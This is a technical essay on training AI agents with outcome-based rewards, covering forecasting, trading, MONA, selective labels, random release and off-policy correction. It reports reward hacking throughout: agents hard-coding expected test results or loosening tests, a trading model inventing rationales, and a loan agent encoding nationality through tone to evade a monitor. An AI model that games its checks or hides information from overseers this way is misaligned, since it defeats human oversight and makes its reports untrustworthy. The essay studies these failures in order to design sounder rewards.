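Most work has no answer key, so agents have to be scored against what later happens. Forecasting is the clearest example. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The model reads headlines from before a chosen date and states a probability p that the event will happen. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is −(p − y)², the negative of the Brier score, which doesn't depend on how persuasive the model's explanation is.

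If the event's true chance is q, the average reward is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero when p = q, so honest forecasts earn the most. The second term is due to chance, and skill can't reduce it.

Luck doesn't bias the reward, but it makes single results misleading. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. The correct forecast of 0.7 earns −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't, or −0.21 on average. A forecast of 1 earns 0 or −1, or −0.30 on average. The forecast of 1 is worse on average but earns more on about seven such questions out of ten, so the model learns to avoid it only because its occasional losses are large.

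An algorithm that discards the size of the loss therefore trains agents to be overconfident. Standard GRPO does this because it divides each answer's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. If the group contains only these two forecasts, the better one always scores +1 and the worse one −1, so the certain forecast scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. Without the division, it scores −0.045 on average, as it should.

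Turtel and colleagues saw this happen with standard GRPO, where 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but the model began to mix Chinese into its English and write gibberish, so the researchers had to add penalties for both. Their best version, which used a different algorithm and 100,000 additional machine-generated questions, reached a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25). The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and the market's prices scored 0.151.

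*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports less encouraging results. When pure chance entered the feedback, the noise did harm in most cases, and the model rarely did better than one that had learned only the answer format. One response is to train on more questions. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that poses about 500 new questions a day, stores the model's searches and forecasts, and fills in the rewards the next evening, leaving out any question that has no clear outcome yet. Three openly available models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds of this training.

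### Market returns

Share prices are a harder test because luck affects the result much more. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to pick stocks from the day's Chinese financial news. The model's reward was its portfolio's return over the next ten days, after trading costs, minus the market index's return. Over the following four months, the trained model returned 37.6% on Chinese shares, compared with 32.6% for the untrained model.

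Meanwhile, the model's reasoning got much worse. A judge model's score for how well the evidence, reasoning and decision fitted together fell from 0.90 to 0.44, and the hallucination rate rose from 2% to 23%. On American shares, which were not part of its training, the model returned 12.6%, compared with 16.9% for the untrained model. Sun and colleagues conclude that it had memorised recent winners and was inventing reasons for choosing them. Returns alone would not have revealed this. In *AStockArena* (2026), a test of 13 trading agents, Claude Opus 4.5 returned 10.84% even though 68.3% of its annotated trading points showed gaps in the decision process.

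*Trade-R1* addresses this by bringing back a judge, which gives a score s between 0 and 1. The reward is r(0.5 + s) for a positive return r and r(2 − s) for a negative one, so poor reasoning shrinks gains and enlarges losses. The score recovered to 0.97, though this is less impressive because training rewarded the score directly. The Chinese return hardly changed, and the American one rose to 15.3%, still no better than without training. The researchers also tried a simpler formula, r × s, under which weak reasoning makes a loss smaller. The model seems to have exploited this, as the score averaged 0.58 on losing picks and 0.71 on winning ones. A judge can steady a noisy outcome reward, but part of the worker's reward then depends on a verdict again.

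Liu and Chen (2026), in *OOM-RL*, used trading results to correct a whole team of language-model agents. The agents wrote and revised the code of a trading system, which invested the researchers' own money in Chinese shares for 20 months. *OOM-RL* formally defines the reward as the return after trading costs, with a heavy penalty if the account loses 20% of its starting capital. The name stands for out-of-money reinforcement learning, but as Liu and Chen acknowledge, this was not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because the models' weights never changed. Instead, when the system lost money, a person worked out why and told the agents what to fix.

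Real losses exposed a fault in the first strategy that did not appear in simulation, which had left out trading costs. The strategy turned over the whole portfolio about 67 times a year, and at 0.08% per trade this costs at least 5% of the capital annually. In its first 73 trading days, the system made an annualized 11% while the market index rose an annualized 48%.

The later success is harder to interpret. Over the last 94 trading days, the system beat the market by about 30% a year after adjustment for its exposure to market movements, but a result that good would arise by chance about 9% of the time (p = 0.094). From the reported figures, an edge of 30% a year would take about 130 trading days to reach twice its standard error. An edge of 10%, which would still be very good for most fund managers, would take nine times as long, or nearly five years. Over the full study, the trading system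 returned 30.1%, while a simple mix of cash, bonds, gold and an index fund returned 39.8%.

### One result for several agents

Liu and Chen could not have identified the cause of even a clear profit, because they changed the trading frequency, the models and the rules for testing code during the study. The strictest of those rules took effect in the final week. They acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of these changes. In practice, the person who diagnosed each loss also decided which part of the system to blame.

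When a team shares one outcome, each agent's reward depends less on its own work and more on its colleagues'. Suppose five coding agents each contribute a patch to a release, and each earns 1 if the whole release works and 0 otherwise. If all five are careful, the release works with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. If one of them polishes instead, this falls to 0.6 × 0.8⁴, or 25%. The polishing agent's expected reward falls by 8 points, compared with 20 if it were rewarded for its own patch alone. Its four colleagues also lose 8 points, even though they were careful. Detecting the difference takes about 242 releases of each kind, compared with 40 patches in each style when every patch has its own outcome. Where separate outcomes don't exist, someone has to estimate what each agent contributed.

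A single agent has the same problem with its own steps. A forecaster searches for information and then turns it into a probability. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that maximizing the forecasting reward amounts to minimizing the sum of two gaps, one from information the agent failed to find and one from failing to use what it found, but the reward shows only the sum. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) lists the consequences: outcome rewards give little guidance about intermediate steps, can teach a model to fall back on how often such events usually happen, and can encourage reasoning that merely rationalizes an outcome.

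### Gaming the outcome measure

Rewarding agents for the true outcome, y, would end gaming if developers could observe y directly. Instead, they have to rely on a measure of y, such as a test suite or the absence of bug reports, and the worker now has a reason to exploit that measure.

Suppose the developers in the example use a test suite that passes every sound patch and fails every ordinary defective one. Careful work then earns an average reward of 0.80. Now suppose the agent learns to write code that recognises the tests. Its share of sound patches falls to 60% as a result, but a share f of its defective patches passes. Its average reward is now 0.6 + 0.4f, which exceeds 0.80 when f is above 0.5. An agent that can read the tests and hard-code the expected results could push f close to 1.

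The same calculation applies here as for the lenient reviewer, with the tests in the reviewer's place. Unlike a reviewer's verdict, test results don't depend on tidy formatting or a confident description, so the easiest tricks stop working. Other tricks still work, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified's tests suggests.

An agent with access to the test files can cheat even more easily by changing them. Liu and Chen guard against this by locking the tests while an agent writes code. The agent can still read and run them, and the system compares a digital fingerprint of the files before and after. When an agent writes tests, the system locks the code instead. The tests must also exercise at least 95% of the code. Liu and Chen don't compare this setup with an unlocked system, so it is unknown how much cheating the lock prevents, but it takes little effort to add and is hard to argue against.

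Forecasters usually can't alter the events they predict, but information about the outcomes can leak into their data. A question about whether something will happen before a deadline can resolve early only if it happens, so a set of already resolved questions overrepresents events that happened. Turtel and colleagues included such questions in their test set only if the original deadline had passed. They also trained on each question only once, in date order, because a second pass taught the model the answers.

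Training on outcomes can also fail because the model skips reasoning steps or because the scoring rule gives too little signal. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), training on outcomes alone led to consistent reward hacking and incomplete reasoning, so the researchers had to fine-tune the model on examples of proper reasoning before training it on outcomes. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that the Brier score gives little signal on hard questions, where a model's confidence is low whether or not its guess is right. Adding a bonus for correct answers raised accuracy without worsening the Brier score, and the model answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples.

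### The case for approval over outcomes

A better measure would fix all of these problems, but *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) raises an objection that applies even to a good measure.

When a task has several steps, ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that come after it. The agent can therefore learn strategies whose early steps make sense only because of a later reward, and an overseer may have no idea what those steps are for. Such a strategy can be brilliant. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts thought was a blunder until after the game. But Go has a perfectly specified goal, while in most work the reward is imperfect, and a strategy that scores well but baffles the overseer may be exploiting a flaw in the reward that nobody knows about.

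MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary training teaches the agent to choose the action that maximizes the current reward plus the expected sum of later ones. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future, made without looking at what happens afterward. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training reinforces only the steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

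Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a model from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash family. In a programming task, the agent first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passed them. With MONA, the agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate, trustworthy set. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in that MONA gave the test-writing step no credit for the code's later success.

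Defenders of outcome-based rewards can easily answer this experiment by saying that the agent should be rewarded according to the trustworthy tests and should not build its own measure. The second experiment is harder for them to answer.

Here the agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, and cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the agent scored well above the 70% possible from cash flow and received almost no penalties, because it learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an otherwise identical English applicant's finances with doubt. When the researchers swapped the nationalities without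 changing anything else, the agent's performance collapsed. The agent trained with MONA stayed near 70%, and the swap did not affect it.

The outcome measure was sound in this case. According to the data, the agent's decisions were correct, but the way it reached them was faulty. A more accurate measure of y would only have strengthened the incentive.

MONA works only if approval stays independent of results. In another run, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, and used the result as the approval score. The agent soon learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality began to affect the decisions again.

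### What approval costs

An overseer's approval is itself a verdict, so MONA gives up the decoupling that outcome-based reward was meant to achieve. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not prevent single-step tricks, such as flattery, and that the agent still has an incentive to influence whoever approves. A polished patch is one such trick. If the example's reviewer supplied the approval, polishing would again earn more reward than careful work, and the reviewer would regain its full leverage. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step tricks are easier to spot than long strategies, which is plausible for small steps but much less so for a patch of several thousand lines.

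Rewarding each role for its own outcome also provides some of MONA's protection. The solver in MarsRL gets no reward from what the corrector does later, so it has no incentive to plant hints for the corrector in its solution. The loan agent's trick depended on reward flowing back from the decision to the summary. A developer could prevent this by rewarding the summary for its own quality, but somebody would have to judge that quality because a summary has no answer key. The case for outcome rewards is strongest when every step has a result that can be checked separately, while approval is easier to justify when the only result comes at the end of a long chain.

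MONA lowers performance. An agent trained on approval would have great difficulty finding a move like AlphaGo's, because no overseer would have seen the point of it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead, because they considered those systems too weak to justify the loss in performance.

Approval also has to be good enough to learn from. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) revisits a third MONA experiment, in which an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and collect the reward twice. In the original results, the agent cheated this way 91.5% of the time with ordinary training. With perfect approval, it never cheated and did the job properly 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with estimates from simple trained classifiers. In the best run,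 the agent also never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. Training was at least 300 times shorter than in the original, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result may therefore reflect too little training rather than a flaw in learned approval.

The coding agent's incentive to manipulate later results depends largely on how much work each reward covers. If the reward for a patch depends on that patch alone, the agent gains nothing by using it to help a later one pass. If the developers instead rewarded the agent for the state of the whole project after three months, it could gain by loosening a test in the first week so that its patches pass in the tenth, and a reviewer reading one patch at a time would be unlikely to notice.

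## Learning the outcome of work the verifier rejected

Rewarding the agent with y requires someone to eventually learn y for every patch. But a rejected patch never ships, so users never run it and any defects stay hidden. The simplest way for developers to handle this is to give a reward of 1 for a patch that ships and turns out to be sound, and 0 for anything else, which makes the reward v × y.

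In the worked example, this gives a careful patch a reward of 0.72 and a polished one 0.54, which ranks the two styles correctly. But the reviewer still decides which patches can earn a reward, so if it rejects everything, both styles earn zero and the agent learns nothing.

A less extreme reviewer also distorts the reward. In the earlier example of rewriting an old module, 90% of the patches were sound, but the reviewer accepted only half of the sound ones. Rewriting therefore earns 0.45, compared with 0.72 for ordinary careful work, and the agent still learns to avoid the better approach. The reviewer can also still extract favours. If it again rejects one otherwise acceptable patch in ten when the agent refuses a demand, the agent earns more by complying as long as this lowers soundness by less than 8 percentage points. The limit was almost 11 points when the reward depended on acceptance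 alone, so rewarding shipped, sound work removes only about a quarter of the reviewer's leverage.

Developers could instead drop rejected patches from the training data and average y over the rest. Careful work would then score 95%, polished work 66% and rewriting 96%. But defects that the reviewer catches would not lower the agent's score. An agent whose patches were sound only half the time would score 100% if its failures were all obvious enough for the reviewer to reject. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example of a related failure. A model learns only from cases it accepted, all of which had good outcomes, and training pushes it to the edge of its permitted range.

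### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studied what happens when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. Its main example is bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether that defendant would have failed to return. The released defendants are not a random sample, and the judge may have relied on information that isn't in the records. A closely related problem in medicine is verification bias, which arises when only selected patients receive the definitive test for a disease (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026).

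D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made small loans. Repayment records could show whether a model was right to refuse a loan that a human officer had approved, but there were no such records for loans that the model would have approved and the officer had refused.

Without further assumptions, an evaluator can only put bounds on the missing outcomes, by supposing that all of them were bad and then that all of them were good. Here are the bounds for the coding agent:

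| Per 100 patches | Shipped and sound | Shipped and defective | Rejected | Possible share sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 72 | 4 | 24 | 72% to 96% |
| Polished | 54 | 28 | 18 | 54% to 72% |
| Rewriting the module | 45 | 2 | 53 | 45% to 98% |

Careful work is at least as good as polished work, however good or bad the rejected patches were. We can't tell from the bounds whether rewriting is better than ordinary careful work, because the reviewer rejected more than half of the rewrites.

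Lakkaraju and colleagues get further by using differences between decision-makers. Their method, called contraction, starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released. The algorithm under test selects the riskiest of them for detention until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the evaluator compares the two failure rates. This works if the judges receive comparable cases. A pipeline with several reviewers could use the same method, but it would provide no information about patches that even the most lenient reviewer rejects.

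Another common approach gives more weight to observed cases that resemble the missing ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two assumptions to obtain exact estimates. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded features, the outcome is unrelated to whether anyone observed it. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. A reviewer breaks the first assumption by rejecting work for a fault that the records don't mention, and the second by always rejecting rewrites.

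*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the experts used. It proposes adding training labels for cases on which the experts consistently agree, treating their agreement as a sign that they are right. These labels may help to train a predictor, but using them to reward an agent would again make its reward depend on the verifier's opinion.

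### Releasing a random share

Randomly releasing some rejected work satisfies both assumptions by design. Accepted patches ship as usual, and each rejected patch has a fixed chance, such as 5%, of being run in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the software) or released to a few users.

Let e be the chance that a patch's outcome becomes known, which is 1 for an accepted patch and 0.05 for a rejected one. The worker earns y/e if the outcome becomes known and 0 if it doesn't. This is *inverse-probability weighting*. For a given patch and verdict, the average reward over the random draw is

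e × (y/e) + (1 − e) × 0 = y

The chance e cancels, so the average reward doesn't depend on the reviewer's verdict. A sound patch earns 1 if the reviewer accepts it. If rejected, it earns 20 one time in 20 and 0 otherwise, which also averages 1. A defective patch earns 0 either way. Careful work therefore averages 0.80 and polished work 0.60, even if the reviewer rejects everything. Rewriting averages 0.90, and refusing the reviewer's demands doesn't lower the average reward.

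The draw must not depend on the quality of the patch, and the developers must record the probability they used. They must also avoid shrinking the large rewards. If they capped rewards at 5 to stabilize training, a rejected sound patch would earn 5 one time in 20, or 0.25 on average, so rejection would cut the average reward for sound work by three-quarters. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which made forecasters overconfident, can also distort these rewards.

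The payments company Stripe used this method to evaluate and retrain its fraud detector. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, describes a detector that became much worse when the company retrained it a year later with the same features and algorithm. The earlier version had blocked suspicious payments, so their outcomes were missing from the new data. To remedy this, Stripe let through a small share of the payments that the detector would have blocked.

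Manapat illustrates the arithmetic with invented figures. Suppose the detector flags 100,000 of a million payments, Stripe lets 5,000 of those through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 flagged ones, so an estimated 80,000 of the flagged payments are fraudulent. If the detector missed another 10,000 fraudulent payments, it caught 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

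### The price in variance and bad releases

The average reward is correct, but individual rewards become much more erratic. Of every 100 careful patches, 72 are sound and accepted and earn 1. Another eight are sound and rejected, and each has a 5% chance of earning 20. The average squared reward is therefore

0.72 × 1² + 0.08 × 0.05 × 20² = 0.72 + 1.60 = 2.32

Subtracting 0.64, the square of the mean, leaves a variance of 1.68, compared with 0.16 if every outcome were known. The table shows how a higher release rate reduces the noise. The number of patches needed to tell the styles apart is calculated as before.

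| Release rate | Variance, careful | Variance, polished | Patches needed in each style | Rejected defective patches released, per 100 careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.68 | 1.38 | 306 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.78 | 166 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 96 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.30 | 54 | 8 |
| 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 40 | 16 |

At 5%, the method favours the right style but needs nearly as many patches as rewarding acceptance, which needed 367. It also adds 0.8 defective patches per 100 to the four the reviewer already lets through.

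The figure of 306 is optimistic because the estimate of how often careful work is sound depends heavily on a few patches. A batch of 306 careful patches contains, on average, only about 1.2 that are sound, rejected and released. There is a 29% chance that it contains none, and careful work will then appear sound only about 72% of the time.

The reviewer can also still affect how noisy the rewards are. If it rejects everything, the average rewards stay at 0.80 and 0.60, but telling the styles apart takes about 2,700 patches in each style. A hostile reviewer can therefore make learning very slow, though it can no longer mislead the agent on average.

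Stripe reduced the cost by varying the release rate. It let through more of the payments near the blocking threshold, where the detector was least sure, and very few of those that were almost certainly fraudulent. The weights correct for the unequal rates. But a payment released with a probability of one in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, and Manapat reports that Stripe's 90-day performance estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. A coding pipeline that based release rates on the reviewer's confidence would need a minimum rate. Otherwise the reviewer could bring the rate close to zero by reporting that it was certain.

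The calculation also assumes that cases don't affect one another. A fraudster may try the same card ten times, so Manapat recommends releasing or blocking a whole payment session. Patches that build on each other also need to be released or blocked as a group.

### The same problem in decision markets

Work on *decision markets* reached the same weighting by starting from a different problem. In a decision market, experts forecast what would happen under each option, and a decision-maker then chooses one. Only the forecasts for the chosen option can be checked against an outcome.

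*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market forecast is a 60% chance of finishing on time for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. The expert earns nothing by reporting this honestly, because the manager hires B and the improved forecast for A is never scored. If the expert instead falsely claims that B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert profits from having corrected A's forecast.

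Othman and Sandholm had identified the problem in 2010. Hudson (2024) retells their example in *Joint Scoring Rules*. One option succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time. The decision-maker takes the option the expert rates higher, then scores the expert by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. An honest expert scores −0.69 on average. An expert that rates the better option at 20% and the worse one at its true 25% gets the worse one chosen and scores −0.56 on average, because the result of an option that usually fails is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always follows a single expert's forecasts, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably get the best option chosen.

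A payment that favours good outcomes can avoid this. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that a single expert who receives a share of the profit will recommend the most profitable option, which the decision-maker can then take. Paying the worker for sound patches that ship is similar, and it would work well if the worker decided what shipped, but in the pipeline the reviewer decides.

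For forecasts, Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can make honesty the uniquely best policy if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The condition is necessary because, if an option has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same score from any given forecast. The same forecast is then best for both, and it can't be honest for both. The condition is sufficient because the market can divide the score for the chosen option by the chance of choosing it. The chances then cancel, as they did for patches, and each expert expects the same total as if every option had been tried. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly only if any question might be graded and those less likely to be graded count for more.

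The proof assumes that

- there are finitely many options and outcomes, and the decision-maker observes the chosen option's outcome;
- experts maximize their average score and don't mind risk;
- each expert considers only the current forecast's score, and not how it might mislead others for later gain;
- experts have no stake in which option wins;
- experts already hold their beliefs and don't have to pay to investigate.

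Reinforcement learning fits the assumption about risk fairly well, since it maximizes average reward. The last two assumptions are harder to satisfy, because a worker that still gets a small bonus for acceptance has a stake in the decision, and investigating a bug takes effort.

The theorem is also about forecasts, whereas the coding agent produces patches. It applies more directly if the agent must state the probability p that its patch is sound. Suppose the agent scores −(p − y)² when a patch ships, where y is 1 if the patch is sound and 0 if it isn't, and scores 0 when the patch doesn't ship. If the agent believes a patch has an 80% chance of being sound, reporting 80% gives it an average score of −0.16 when the patch ships. It scores 0 if it gets the reviewer to reject the patch, so it gains by making good work look bad. With random release and weighting, its expected score is −0.16 whatever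 the reviewer decides.

Small probabilities cause as much trouble here as at Stripe. Chen and colleagues show that the decision-maker's worst-case payment has no limit if the chance of choosing some option can be arbitrarily close to zero. They also doubt that a manager would hire the slower developer because of a lottery. Hudson adds that people may not know their exact probabilities of choosing each option, and that very small probabilities require enormous amounts of training data. Software can commit to a lottery more easily than a manager can, because its developers can build the random draw into the pipeline.

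Hudson instead proposes giving each of two or more forecasters its own score minus the average of the others' scores. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision towards a predictable option, because doing so raises everyone's score equally. In equilibrium the decision-maker can always take the best option without a lottery, although the main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The rejected options still go untested, so this method can't provide a reward for a rejected patch.

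### When nobody can release the rejected work

Two-thirds of the rejected patches in the example are defective. Releasing a few of them may be tolerable if the worst result is a misplaced button, but not if a patch could delete customers' data or expose their passwords, even at a release rate of one in 20. For such patches, developers need another way to estimate the outcome.

Whether developers can learn the outcome of rejected work depends on what they count as the outcome. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that exist only after acceptance. A calculation error is in the patch whether or not the patch ships, so developers may find it by replaying recorded traffic through the patched program. Users don't react to a new feature until they have used it, so a simulation can only estimate their reactions.

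*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) shows how a decision-maker can avoid using a lottery. The decision-maker has a private signal about the options and scores the experts on how well they predict that signal instead of the outcome. Since the signal is available whatever the decision, the decision-maker can always choose the option that looks best. The method requires a signal that is correlated with the outcome, and experts who can't collude with whoever supplies the signal.

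A replay test on every patch could serve as such a signal. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, each signal is right two-thirds of the time. A replay test that accurate would reward careful work at 0.60 and polished work at 0.53, and telling them apart would take about 440 patches in each style. At 90% accuracy, the rewards would be 0.74 and 0.58, and 68 patches in each style would be enough. The agent can therefore learn faster from a good replay test than from a 5% release, without anything the reviewer rejected being shipped. But the test's errors must be equally common in both styles, or the agent will learn to exploit them as it exploited the reviewer's.

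Developers should apply the replay test to accepted patches as well. Suppose they instead judge accepted patches by real use, which reveals every defect, and rejected patches by a replay that misses half of them. A defective patch then earns 0 if the reviewer accepts it and 0.5 on average if the reviewer rejects it. The reward again depends on the verdict, and the agent now benefits when its bad work is rejected. A release to a handful of users creates the same problem if they encounter fewer bugs than the full user base would.

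The worker must also have no influence over the test. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) analyses paid advisers whose reports may affect a decision but should not affect the label that determines their pay. If a report can shift the probabilities of the possible labels by at most ε, the advantage of honesty shrinks by at most 2Lε, where L measures how strongly pay depends on the label. If the coding agent is paid 0 or 1 and careful work has a 0.20 advantage, careful work still earns more as long as the agent's own text can shift the probability of passing the test by less than 10 percentage points. Keeping the patch's description and the agent's own tests out of the replay would help limit this influence.

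Replay can't reveal some outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns predicting patients' neurological recovery when treatment decisions can prevent anyone from seeing whether they would have recovered. It evaluates predictions against the real outcome where that is known, and otherwise against experts' judgments of what would have happened. For a rejected patch, the equivalent is an independent engineer's opinion, which is another verdict, but one the original reviewer doesn't control.

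A pipeline can combine these methods by releasing a random sample of ordinary rejected patches and sending dangerous ones to replay or to an engineer. Something other than the reviewer must decide which patches are dangerous, perhaps a fixed rule based on the files a patch changes. Otherwise, if dangerous patches earned no reward, the reviewer could deny the worker its reward for any patch by labeling it dangerous.

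## Holding rewards back until the outcome is known

Even when a patch ships, its outcome is known only 30 days after the agent wrote it. Developers can hold the reward back until then. This makes the reward more accurate, but by the time it arrives, it applies to the work of an older version of the agent.

Deferred pay works like this:

1. The pipeline stores the task, the patch, the version of the policy that wrote it, and the probability that this version gave to each token.
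2. The reviewer gives its verdict, and the pipeline records e, the chance that the outcome will become known.
3. The patch runs for 30 days, and the agent gets no reward for it.
4. The developers record y, using the same rule for every patch.
5. If the outcome became known, the patch earns y/e, and otherwise it earns 0. The training system updates the current policy, correcting for the fact that an older one wrote the patch.

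Developers who don't want to wait can give v as the reward at once and correct it when they learn y, which is known in finance as a clawback. Or they can reward an early sign that predicts the outcome, such as three days without a failure. The table shows the average rewards in the worked example, assuming that developers eventually learn every outcome and that 40% of defects show up within three days.

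| Reward | Careful | Polished | Arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, y | 0.80 | 0.60 | 30 days |
| Provisional pay, v | 0.76 | 0.82 | the review |
| Correction to it, y − v | 0.04 | −0.22 | 30 days |
| No failure in three days | 0.92 | 0.84 | three days |

### Paying first and correcting later

Clawbacks are best known from banking. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2014) examines proposals to make banks defer bonuses and reclaim them later. In its model, an employee brings in business, which the employer sees immediately, and also has to be diligent, which shows only gradually. Similarly, a coding agent's accepted patches are visible immediately, but their soundness shows only gradually.

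For a trained model, a clawback is a second update on the same patch. An accepted patch that turns out to be defective gets −1, and a rejected one that turns out to be sound gets +1. The provisional reward and the correction add up to the outcome y, so the total doesn't depend on the verdict. On average, careful work earns 0.06 less than polished work from the provisional reward but 0.26 more from the correction, for a net advantage of 0.20.

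Because the agent receives only the provisional rewards for the first 30 days, it learns to polish its work, and the later corrections have to undo a month of training.

The corrections also need to count in full. If they count for only a fraction c of their full weight, careful work still earns more as long as 0.26c is greater than 0.06, or c is above about 23%. But flipping the verdict still changes the worker's total reward by 1 − c, so with half-weighted corrections the reviewer keeps half its influence over that reward.

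### Learning from an old policy's work

Cursor's training process avoids most of this problem because its feedback is fast. Jackson and colleagues report that users respond within an hour of a suggested edit, so with a new checkpoint every five hours, nearly all the training data comes from the current policy. At that pace, an outcome that took 30 days to arrive would be for a policy 144 checkpoints old. Jackson and colleagues expect training on another policy's data (*off-policy* training) to be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. They also expect feedback to become slower but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, since users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

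The standard correction multiplies each old example by the ratio ρ, the probability that the current policy would produce that output divided by the probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy polished half its patches and the current one polishes 90%. Polished patches then get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and careful ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted share of sound patches is

0.5 × 1.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.62

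which is exactly the current policy's share, estimated without waiting for any of its own outcomes.

Weighting old examples by ρ adds variance. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect by the effective sample size, n/(1 + Var ρ), which is the number of fresh examples as informative as n old ones. Here the variance of ρ is 0.64, so 100 old patches are as informative as about 61 fresh ones.

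That loss is mild because the example has only two styles. A real patch contains thousands of tokens, and its ratio is the product of all their ratios. If each token's ratio varied independently with a variance of just 0.001, it would take about seven old patches of 2,000 tokens to match one fresh patch. At 10,000 tokens, it would take about 22,000 old patches. Exact correction is therefore impractical for long outputs unless the policy has barely changed.

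Most systems use a correction that takes less compute, clipping or masking extreme ratios. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) lists several versions, many of which weight each token only by its own ratio. *REVO* (2026) points out that this corrects for how likely the current policy is to choose a token given the text before it, but not for how likely the policy is to have written that text.

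Recent results conflict on how stale training data can be. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for every algorithm tested when the number of updates per batch rose from four to 16. But Zheng (2025) reports in *Prosperity before Collapse* that training was stable on data at least 256 updates old, with results as good as those from fresh data.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, went further and made 1,024 updates from each batch. With the usual limits on the ratio, 0.8 to 1.2, learning stalled. With limits of 0 to 5, it began well and then collapsed. They traced the collapse to below-average answers that the model had already learned to avoid. Training kept adjusting the later tokens of these answers, even though the model would no longer write the text leading up to them. They fixed this by dropping a below-average answer once any of its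 tokens had become far less likely than when the model wrote it, for example 10,000 times less likely. The method then matched or beat standard training on four of five models and took about a third less time.

Training stability depends on the learning rate as well as the age of the data. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, found that if the policy generating the data is refreshed a tenth as often, the largest stable learning rate is roughly a tenth as large. Lowering the rate can also just delay collapse. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the rate roughly doubled the number of updates before collapse, so a long stretch of rising reward doesn't show that training is stable.

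These results come mainly from mathematics problems that a program can grade immediately, so the researchers could always get fresh graded answers. A coding agent that changes every five hours never has a 30-day outcome for its current version. Its developers could imitate Tian and colleagues by keeping the deployed policy fixed for a month, training on all the outcomes and then releasing the result. The data would be fresh at the start of each stage, but the agent could improve at most 12 times a year. The four stages in Tian and colleagues' experiment would take at least four months.

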